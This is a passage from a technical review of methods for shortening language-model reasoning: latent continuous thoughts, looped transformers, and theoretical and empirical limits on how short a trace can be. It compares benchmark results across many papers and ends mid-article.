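The model compares the second thought with g and h by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 0.25 for g and 0 for h, so the answer is G. The model reaches it in two thoughts instead of six visits. Computer scientists call this method breadth-first search. Its weakness here is that the weights shrink as the number of paths grows. With two links from every point, each weight would be about 0.001 after ten steps, and noise could easily obscure it.

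Hao and colleagues looked for this pattern in ProsQA, a set of puzzles they built from statements such as "every yimpus is a boompus". The puzzles average 23 points and 36 links. The researchers made the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and read off the probability of each possible next point. In one puzzle, "lempus" was the most probable of the four possible first steps, at 0.33. After the second thought, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, so it had not committed to "lempus".

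### Search against arithmetic

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, separately on GSM8K and on ProsQA. They also tested versions that kept the staged training but used no continuous thoughts. One replaced the thoughts with pause tokens, which are fixed inputs that add computation but pass no information from one step to the next.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
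| --- | --- | --- |
| Written trace | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On GSM8K, Coconut used about 8 tokens instead of the 25 in a written reasoning trace, but its accuracy was 9 percentage points lower. On ProsQA, its accuracy was almost 20 points higher than with a written trace.

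Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, explain this contrast in Coconut's results by how firmly a model commits to one option at each step, measured by the probability of the most likely option. That probability stays close to 1 in written reasoning, which suits exact calculation but closes off alternatives, and is lower in latent reasoning, which suits search.

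Their argument about arithmetic is that choosing a token works like rounding. If small errors shift the model's hidden state without changing which token is most likely, the written token is the same and the errors disappear. A continuous thought passes them on. If every step adds an independent error of the same size, the expected squared error after M steps, relative to that of one step, is

(1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

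where L is the factor by which a step stretches the difference between two states. With L at 1.2, the error is 2.4 times as large after two steps and 18 times after six. With L at 0.8, it is 2.6 times as large after six steps and never exceeds 2.8. The formula thus predicts serious damage only if the steps magnify errors. The comparison also leaves out errors large enough to change the token, which put a wrong number into the written trace for later steps to build on.

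The evidence for the part of the theory about search is weaker. Zou and colleagues leave out the two versions without continuous thoughts, which scored 95.5% and 96.6% on ProsQA. Nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA came from the staged training. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 10 points over pause tokens, so they helped most on the task that should suit them least under the theory.

### CODI: learning from the model's own written trace

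Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replace the stages with self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. As teacher, it learns to write the full trace and the answer. As student, it sees the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. Training minimises three terms together:

loss = α × teacher's errors + β × student's errors + γ × distance

The first two terms measure ordinary errors in predicting text, and α, β and γ are weights. The distance, averaged over all layers, compares the hidden states of teacher and student at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that token the teacher has read the whole written trace, so its hidden state should contain what the trace contributed. The student has to reach the same state using only its own thoughts.

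Shen and colleagues remove the last step of the trace from the teacher's text. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its hidden state would reflect only the copying. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the distance term instead lowered it to 24.5%.

CODI scored 43.7% on GPT-2, close to the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written traces, and took 0.06 seconds per problem instead of 0.17. It fell further behind on Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 55.6% against 61.6%. The written traces were equations of about 25 tokens, so they had little wording to remove. Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on traces in full sentences. There, CODI replaced about 62 tokens with 8 and scored 35.3%, against 34.8% with written traces.

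CODI always produces the same thoughts for the same question, so a user cannot sample several attempts and take a vote, as they could with written traces.

### Mixing vectors and words

Coconut and CODI turn the whole trace into vectors. Xie and colleagues argue that this loses some parts of the trace, especially numbers. They trained a compressor that turns a few tokens into one vector and applied it to Qwen3-4B's traces on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Compressing random stretches of two to five tokens cut accuracy from 54.7% to 17.3%, while compressing only the text between the numbers cut it to 51.8%.

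Selective Latent Thinking, their method, makes this choice as the model reasons:

1. A small decoder drafts the next few tokens of the trace, up to five.
2. A gate gives each drafted token a confidence score and accepts tokens from the start of the draft until one falls below the threshold.
3. The compressor turns the accepted tokens into one vector, which becomes the main model's next input.
4. If the gate accepts nothing, the main model writes the next token in words.

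In the jacket problem, the gate might accept "so the full price" and leave "60 / 0.75 = 80" in words.

Training starts with the compressor, which learns to produce vectors from which the main model can predict the text that follows. The decoder then learns to imitate the main model's predictions, while the gate learns where the decoder and the main model agree. Finally, GRPO trains the whole system with a reward for correct answers that falls with each token the main model writes.

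Llama-3.2-1B averaged 54.1% with 26 reasoning tokens across GSM8K, GSM-Hard and two easier sets of arithmetic problems. With full written traces, it averaged 56.9% and used 62 tokens. Coconut, retrained on the same data, averaged 30.7%.

The loss was greater on Qwen3-4B, where accuracy fell from 79.2% to 72.7% as the trace shrank from 70 tokens to 33. Most of the difference came from GSM-Hard, where accuracy fell by 15 points. TokenSkip, which keeps the trace in words, scored 73.5% with 40 tokens. Selective Latent Thinking matched that score with 34 tokens when Xie and colleagues changed the gate's threshold, so most of the saving on this model did not require vectors.

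### Closing the gap in arithmetic

Earlier latent methods fall further behind written traces as models grow, according to Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Their own method, LOTUS, stays close. These are accuracies on GSM8K, where SIM-CoT is an addition to CODI that trains each thought to contain enough to reconstruct one written step:

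| Model | Written trace | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

LOTUS places 150 latent positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and passes all of them through the model together several times. During training, each block represents one written step, and each position is trained to predict one token of that step. At 3 billion parameters, the latent reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. With traces in full sentences, it took 141 milliseconds compared with 964, and its accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written reasoning.

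This result is evidence against the idea that continuous vectors are inherently bad at arithmetic. But LOTUS gives up much of the freedom that made vectors attractive. When Fan and colleagues converted the finished vectors back into words, the most likely token matched the reference trace 71% of the time. LOTUS computes something close to the written trace, but all at once instead of word by word.

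The method also needs many vectors. Accuracy was 70.0% with 25 vectors per step, 67.5% with five and 49.7% with one. Part of the drop comes from the training method, because a block with one vector is trained on only the first token of its step. Even so, no single vector here replaces 120 tokens.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, found another reason to doubt that capacity is the main obstacle. Their method, FLaRe, first trains an encoder to compress a written trace into eight vectors. A version of Llama-3.2-1B then learns to produce such vectors from the question by flow matching, starting with random noise and refining it in 20 steps. FLaRe reached 97% of the accuracy of written traces in a quarter of the time.

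Unlike CODI, FLaRe can produce different thoughts for the same question, because it starts from noise. Diversity is one of five requirements Ouali and colleagues set for latent thoughts. The thoughts should also help produce the right answer, correspond to reasoning that a decoder can put into words, improve with more computation, and take less computation than a written trace.

In one experiment, increasing the number of vectors from 8 to 32 let the decoder reconstruct 99.4% of the written traces exactly, up from 96.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The 32 vectors stored more detail, all of which the model had to generate from the question alone.

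The vectors are also difficult to read. In a later version, the vectors often contained the solution, but the model needed them written out as text to reach it. The model answered 50.7% of the problems correctly from the vectors alone. When a 3-billion-parameter decoder turned the same vectors into text, that text led to the right answer 61.3% of the time.

### Whether the vectors do the work

A thought that looks like a search or a calculation may have no effect on the answer. To test this, researchers change or remove it and see whether the answer changes.

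In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B by setting one of six latent thoughts to zero and letting the model continue. On GSM8K, several of the models changed their answers on 10% to 20% of the problems or more, depending on which thought was missing. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the figure was mostly below 10% and was lower for stronger models.

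They also measured how changing one step affects the others. In written traces, each step mainly influenced the next one, while in latent traces, an early thought often influenced the last one directly.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, went further and removed all the thoughts from GPT-2 models after training:

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
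| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut did just as well without its thoughts on ProsQA, a task where latent reasoning was supposed to be strong. The model with pause tokens also showed the same signs of breadth-first search, even though its thoughts cannot pass information on, so these signs are not evidence that the chain of vectors carries out the search.

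On GSM8K, Coconut did depend on its thoughts. In a second test, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem while inserting the thoughts from another. The inserted thoughts shifted the output towards the other problem's answer on arithmetic, but not on ProsQA.

The model in the last row of the table was trained on a random mixture of stages, and it did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. It had probably kept the ability to write out its steps and used that instead. This makes removal tests harder to interpret, because removing thoughts can cause a model to switch to another method. The change in accuracy then reflects both the loss of the thoughts and the switch.

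The readable contents of CODI's thoughts are also weak evidence. Shen and colleagues converted the thoughts back into words and found the right intermediate result in 97% of correctly solved problems that had only one. Aswal and colleagues found such matches even more often in the model with pause tokens, though it was much less accurate than CODI.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on chess. The model was first trained in stages that replaced sections of a written explanation with continuous vectors, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words, but did not improve the quality of the moves.

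Kshirsagar then replaced the thoughts with either the same fixed vector for every position on the board or random noise of matching size, and neither made a difference. Removing the thoughts lowered performance slightly. Setting them to exactly zero reduced the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The thoughts seem to have affected this model mainly by changing its weights during training, and their content hardly mattered afterwards.

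The zeros probably did so much damage because the model had never processed an input like them. This may also explain some of the changed answers that Li and colleagues found when they set thoughts to zero. Inserting the thoughts from another problem gives better evidence that thoughts can carry a calculation, but that evidence is so far limited to small models and short arithmetic.

### Harder problems and larger models

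Coconut's advantage over answering directly shrank on larger models. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 26.0% to 31.7%, but that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have been trained on so much text that switching them to vectors is harder.

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to latent reasoning. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of tokens, and a continuous thought contains no tokens. Kshirsagar cites two earlier attempts, on different kinds of latent model, that produced no significant gain.

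A newer method, Latent-GRPO, seems to have overcome this. Xie and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added a gate of their own that chooses between words and vectors. In their version, each thought is a weighted average of the vectors for several real tokens, and random noise in the weights makes the rollouts differ. The results show accuracy, with the average reasoning length in brackets:

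| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written, imitation only | 67.4% (2,662) | 13.4% (6,423) | 6.8% (6,550) | 32.1% (3,555) |
| Latent, imitation only | 64.9% (1,070) | 6.7% (1,651) | 6.6% (1,299) | 29.7% (1,214) |
| Written, with GRPO | 75.2% (2,982) | 16.6% (7,500) | 19.8% (6,815) | 38.3% (4,568) |
| Latent-GRPO | 80.4% (929) | 26.6% (2,548) | 23.2% (1,735) | 36.7% (1,384) |
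| Latent-GRPO with the gate | 82.3% (909) | 26.9% (2,279) | 25.8% (1,724) | 38.6% (1,272) |

The strongest result for latent reasoning on hard problems comes from the latent model with the gate. After reinforcement learning, it did at least as well as the model that reasons in words on all four benchmarks, and its reasoning was at most about a third as long.

However, the written model in that comparison was weak. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which started from the same base model, scored 55.7% on the 2024 AIME with written traces in Arora and Zanette's tests. This was twice the latent model's score, but DeepSeek's model used about 13,000 tokens per problem. No latent model in these experiments matched written reasoning at that level, and the experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

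## Looped transformers and more computation per token

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes each token through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. Unlike Coconut, which replaces written steps with hidden vectors, a looped transformer can still write its whole trace in words. Looping might shorten traces, because a model that can work out more before each word may need fewer words. There is good evidence that looping can improve a model, but much less evidence that it shortens traces.

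### What looping saves and what it costs

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, is a simple example. As Raschka explains, it has 22 layers and applies them twice. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1, and the model chooses a token only after the second pass. It therefore makes 44 layer applications with the weights of 22. The table shows the costs relative to a single pass:

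| | 22 layers, once | 22 layers, twice | 44 different layers, once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer weights to store | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computation per token | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| KV cache per token | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Looping saves memory only for the weights. A second pass through the layers doubles the key-value cache, because each layer receives different hidden states and computes new keys and values from them. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that this effectively doubled the peak memory for attention and made the model hard to run on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. If Qwen3-8B applied its 36 layers twice, the cache for a 32,000-token trace would grow from 4.7 to 9.4 gigabytes. Running the layers twice reduces total computation only if the trace becomes less than half as long.

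A repeated layer is not as good as a new one. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) notes that four layers applied three times are not equivalent to twelve different layers.

In their report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the developers explain that they chose two passes because further passes added little and made training slower and less stable. Sharing one cache between the passes halved the total cache size but gave a smaller improvement in performance, so they kept separate caches.

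### Deciding how many loops a token needs

Nanbeige4.2-3B gives every token two passes. Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and several universities, can vary the number. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that apply all their layers up to four times. After each pass, a small classifier called a gate estimates the probability λ that the model should stop there. The software adds these up as

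probability of having stopped by pass n = 1 − (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

and ends the loop once the result reaches a threshold. Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three passes. The running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the loop after two passes and a threshold of 0.8 after three. The fourth pass is always the last.

To train the gate, Zhu and colleagues measured how much each pass improved the prediction of the next token. The gate learned to continue when the latest pass had helped and to stop when it had not. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored about 66% using an average of 2.5 passes, compared with 67% using four.

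Geiping and colleagues (2025) stop the loop without a gate. According to Raschka, their 3.5-billion-parameter model has two initial layers, four shared layers that are repeated, and two final layers. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. After each loop, the software compares the model's next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop and stops looping when they barely differ. For example, if another loop only moves the probability of "80" from 0.90 to 0.91, further loops are unlikely to change the choice. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model can work with different numbers later.

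*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that both rules gave higher accuracy on GSM8K than using the same number of loops for every token, at every average number of loops tested.

Ouro's gate still seems to stop late. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites a study of eight looped models. In most of them, the prediction for the large majority of tokens was already final after the first loop, but Ouro's gate stopped several loops later. Raschka also points out that the version of Ouro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, computes all four passes before selecting one, so stopping early there saves no computation.

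Ouro's cache is easier to shrink than Nanbeige's. Ouro needs a separate cache of the prompt for each pass, but Zhu and colleagues found that it can keep only the last pass's cache for the tokens it generates. This left GSM8K accuracy at 78.9% and lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first pass's cache reduced GSM8K accuracy to 18.7%.

### Which tasks gain from more loops

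Zhu and colleagues ran the larger Ouro model with one to eight loops, although they had trained it with at most four in the later stages. The MMLU scores are for the base model, and the mathematics scores are for a version that writes reasoning traces:

| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
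| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 76.4% | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 24.3% |

With one loop, the model still answered half the MMLU questions correctly but solved almost none of the AIME problems. This could happen even if most tokens settle in the first loop. An MMLU answer is only one token, while an AIME solution takes a long trace. If 95% of the tokens in a 1,000-token trace settle in the first loop, 50 do not, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the solution. The one-loop scores also reflect the training, because the model had learned to reason with four loops.

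A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by training each model with the number of loops it will use. The models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a model that applied two layers once was right 7.5% of the time, and one that applied two layers six times was right 78.0% of the time. A model with twelve different layers, which takes as much computation as the six-loop model, reached only 34.8% with the same amount of training.

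Looping did not help models memorise facts. In a test with invented biographies, models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. Similarly, Geiping and colleagues' model levelled off on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after about eight loops, but continued to improve on grade-school mathematics and programming.

### Looping at equal cost

Comparisons between models of the same size favour looping because the looped model does more computation. Ouro-1.4B performs about as well as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but its four passes take roughly as much computation as one pass through a 5-billion-parameter model.

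*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, makes a fairer comparison. It uses mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. Each token goes through only a few of them, eight in this case, so developers can add experts without adding much computation per token. The researchers matched a looped model to a conventional one in four steps:

1. They applied the middle half of the layers twice. A model with 12 layers then makes 18 layer applications.
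2. To pay for the extra computation, they shortened the hidden vectors, for example from 1,280 numbers to 1,056.
3. To replace the weights this removed, they raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288.
4. They adjusted the attention heads to keep the KV cache about the same size.

The two models then differed by less than 4% in computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. The researchers trained pairs with up to 54 billion parameters, fitted a curve to each type, and estimated how much training compute each needed to predict text equally well. The looped models needed 6.8% to 10.0% less compute at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 14.7% to 18.0% less at 10²¹. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the 18.0% figure runs from 8% to 28%.

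In *SMELT*, two loops worked better than three or four, because each extra loop required a narrower model. An earlier study by Schwethelm and colleagues, which *SMELT* discusses, found that looped models do worse than conventional ones with the same computation. In their formula, r passes through a layer are equivalent to r⁰·⁴⁶ different layers, so two passes take as much computation as two layers but are equivalent to only about 1.4. Their looped models had fewer parameters than the conventional ones, whereas SMELT adds experts to make up the difference.

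*SMELT* therefore gives good evidence that looping can be worth the compute it uses in training. But savings in training compute do not show that a looped model writes a shorter trace.

### Feeding a hidden vector into the next token

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, add a different kind of loop, from one token to the next. Coconut feeds back the final hidden vector in place of the token, while the full-bandwidth transformer feeds back both:

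next input = (A × h) ⊙ σ(B × e)

h is the final hidden vector from the previous step, e is the vector for the token the model has just written, and A and B are learned matrices. σ is again the sigmoid, with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The token controls how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through. Each token still takes one pass through the layers, and in a speed test the feedback slowed generation by only 2.3%.

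Training with feedback takes more computation. Each position depends on the finished result of the one before, so the model cannot process a whole text at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback by running the text through the model two or three times, each time shifting the previous run's hidden vectors along by one position. They do this only in the last quarter of training.

The models had 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to follow requests, feedback raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 67.9%. A conventional model trained on the same amount of text scored 62.9%.

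The effect on length is less clear. When the base model had no worked examples in its prompt, feedback often made its MATH-500 solutions markedly shorter, with equal or better accuracy. But in a broader set of measurements, the median MATH-500 response shrank only from 486 to 467 tokens, and the median programming response grew from 96 to 108.

An early version of the paper said that the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, while the current version says it becomes less pronounced. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because conventional models wrote the tuning examples, so a model that imitates the examples also learns to spell out every step. Training the model on its own responses might preserve the shorter style, but they have not tested this.

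### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The largest model that may use looping is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Just before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and says OpenAI used it in part of the model.

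OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much looping Astra can do, but doesn't establish whether it loops at all. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have up to 200 different layers or apply 100 layers twice. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details about the architecture. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but attributes most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

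Looping alone increases the computing power needed for each prompt. Looping can reduce the total, as Kahn writes that it does, only if the developer also makes the model smaller or the model writes fewer tokens.

### Whether looping shortens traces

In theory, looping could replace part of a trace. Each token builds on the ones before it, so the longest chain of calculations in a trace is roughly the number of layer applications per token times the number of tokens. A model with 44 layer applications per token can do as many calculations in sequence over 1,000 tokens as one with 22 can over 2,000. But looping doesn't give the model more room to write down intermediate results, as a longer trace does.

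A looped model can still write very long traces. Before reinforcement learning, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 25,905 tokens per response on LiveCodeBench programming problems. Training that rewarded correct, well-formed responses without repetition cut this to 15,182 tokens and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.1%. The developers then added a length penalty. The model made two passes through its layers throughout, so looping does not explain the drop in length.

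Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy, although Raschka notes that it does not do so at every effort setting. But the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and neither is known to use looping. Stronger models often need fewer tokens because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Astra's shorter traces may therefore come from its greater ability, looping, or changes in training such as a stronger length penalty.

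Researchers could separate these causes by training four models on the same data:

| Model | Layer applications | Computation per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 layers, once | 22 | 1 |
| 22 wider layers, once | 22 | 2 |
| 44 different layers, once | 44 | 2 |
| 22 layers, twice | 44 | 2 |

All four models would then need the same reinforcement learning on their own rollouts, without a length penalty, so that researchers could compare how many tokens each used at the same accuracy. If the three models with more computation per token all shortened their traces by about the same amount, the cause would be the extra computation, regardless of how it was added. If only the two models with 44 layer applications wrote shorter traces, the cause would be depth. If only the looped model did, the cause would be reusing the same layers. Repeating the experiment with a length penalty would show whether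 looped models can shorten their traces further before they lose accuracy.

Reinforcement learning may be the hardest part. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro without improving the model, partly because fast rollout software is designed for models in which every token takes the same path. Giving every token two passes, as Nanbeige4.2-3B does, would avoid that problem.

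## Which problems lose accuracy when traces are shortened

A model can shorten its trace without losing accuracy if it doesn't need part of the trace or can do the same work in another form. This is possible only up to a point when the answer depends on a long series of intermediate results, because a model that leaves out too many of them gets the answer wrong.

### Why some problems need written steps

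A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so each pass has the same number of sequential steps however long the question is. A longer question lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it has to write more tokens to do more of them in sequence.

Computer scientists describe what one pass can do with circuits, networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that almost all known results place transformers without a trace inside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how their power grows with the number of written steps, for an input of n tokens:

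| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Any power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

A finite-state machine reads its input once, moving between a fixed number of states. Simulating some of these machines appears to be outside TC⁰, though this depends on an unproven conjecture that most experts believe. The base-2 logarithm of the input length n grows slowly, from about 10 for a thousand tokens to about 20 for a million. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of reasoning steps would help with.

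The shell game, in which a player follows a set of cups as someone shuffles them, is a problem of this kind. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) compares it to a standard test for language models. Suppose five cups stand in a row:

| Move | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second | B A C D E |
| Swap the second and fifth | B E C D A |
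| Swap the first and third | C E B D A |

Each row depends on the one before. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, they would give E A C D B instead of B E C D A, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. A network of fixed depth can use a mathematical shortcut for any number of swaps if there are four cups or fewer. If the conjecture is true, no such shortcut exists for five cups. A trace that records the order after each swap solves the puzzle, but it needs one line per swap.

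He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to track the order of items through repeated shuffles, with 60 possible orders. Models that wrote down the order after every shuffle were always right, even with 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to record the order only at intervals also did no better than guessing. Without a trace, a model with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

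He and colleagues also prove that no training method can compress such work into a fixed number of tokens or latent steps. This limit therefore applies to Coconut with six continuous thoughts and to a looped transformer that answers without a trace.

A model can also need a long trace for a problem that one pass could solve in theory. One example is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. This problem is in TC⁰, but transformers have trouble learning it for long strings. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only one position at a time. It proves, without relying on the conjecture, that this transformer's trace must grow in proportion to the string's length. It gives similar limits for multiplication, finding a median, and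 deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

These proofs are about how fast the shortest trace must grow, so they don't rule out using fewer tokens per step. When Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to count 1s, the models could leave out about two of every three steps and still succeed.

### Token complexity

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to measure the shortest sufficient trace for individual problems. They propose that each problem has a token complexity, τ, for a given model:

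the answer is correct if length ≥ τ, and wrong if length < τ

To estimate τ, they gave each question to a model with 31 different prompts. Some set a limit on words, tokens or steps, and others asked the model to use only numbers, ignore grammar or reason in Chinese. For each question, they set τ to the token count that best separated correct responses from wrong ones. On one competition problem, τ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and this threshold misclassified only 2 of the 31 responses.

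Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the thresholds correctly classified 90% to 97% of responses. The wording of the trace seemed to matter much less than its length. On one set, GPT-4o scored 81% with 586 tokens when told to think step by step, 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar, and 42% with 10 tokens when told to give only the answer.

The classification rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same 31 responses they tested it on. Easy questions also raise the rates. If a model answers a question correctly with 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero classifies 90% of the responses correctly, even if length has nothing to do with the three failures. The models wrote only a few hundred tokens per problem, so the results may not apply to traces of 10,000 tokens with many checks and restarts.

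Even so, the estimates imply that GPT-4o could have solved the MATH-500 problems with an average of 172 tokens instead of 635, if the number of tokens each problem needed had been known in advance.

### The same models on different tasks

Most studies of shorter traces use only one or two kinds of problem. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, compared eight sets of questions on the same models, mostly open ones with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They shortened the traces indirectly, by putting several unrelated questions from the same set into one prompt. The reasoning for each question shrank to roughly

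k^−0.54

of its normal length, where k is the number of questions. With ten questions, each one typically got about 29% of its usual tokens, although the exponent varied widely between models and sets.

The table shows the average results with six questions per prompt. OneWordQA asks for facts with one-word or numerical answers, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need a few everyday inferences, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test.

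| Questions | Accuracy alone | Tokens alone | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OneWordQA | 86.6% | 349 | −63% | +1.9 points |
| StrategyQA | 66.9% | 503 | −68% | +2.4 points |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 952 | −57% | −2.3 points |
| MMLU-Redux | 82.9% | 1,188 | −68% | −7.5 points |
| Integrals | 98.3% | 2,416 | −61% | −2.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 95.3% | 3,329 | −42% | −5.7 points |
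| GPQA | 64.7% | 5,802 | −61% | −10.5 points |

On the eighth set, AIME problems, nearly every problem lost accuracy with only three questions per prompt.

Within a set of questions given in one prompt, easy and hard questions lost about the same share of their tokens, but the questions that normally had the longest traces lost the most accuracy. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues conclude that short traces contain more text than the model needs and that long ones are closer to the minimum. Because the other questions in the prompt could also have distracted the model, the researchers then gave it one question at a time and cut off each trace at the length the model had used for that question in the set. Accuracy fell even further, and the questions that normally had the longest traces again lost the most.

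The loss of accuracy varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B used 49% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used 30% fewer and lost 23 points. Models also differed in which questions they began to get wrong, with a correlation of 0.24 between models, compared with 0.81 for the same model with different numbers of questions. A problem that needs a long trace from one model may therefore need only a short one from another.

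### Recall, simple choices and factual questions

Shorter traces do the least harm when a model only has to remember a fact or make a few simple inferences. More reasoning does not help a model recall a fact it never learned. On OneWordQA, the accuracy of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 78% to 84% as its responses shrank from 484 tokens to 86.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gave models more time to reason, rather than less, on the 1,000 factual questions in SimpleQA Verified. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate, but it also gave more made-up answers, as did GPT-5-mini.

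A question's format is a poor guide to how much reasoning it needs. GPQA and MMLU-Redux are multiple-choice tests, yet they had the largest average losses in the table. Early exit can also lower accuracy on factual questions, as it did with DEER, so stopping a trace at an arbitrary point may be worse than not reasoning at all.

### Arithmetic and competition mathematics

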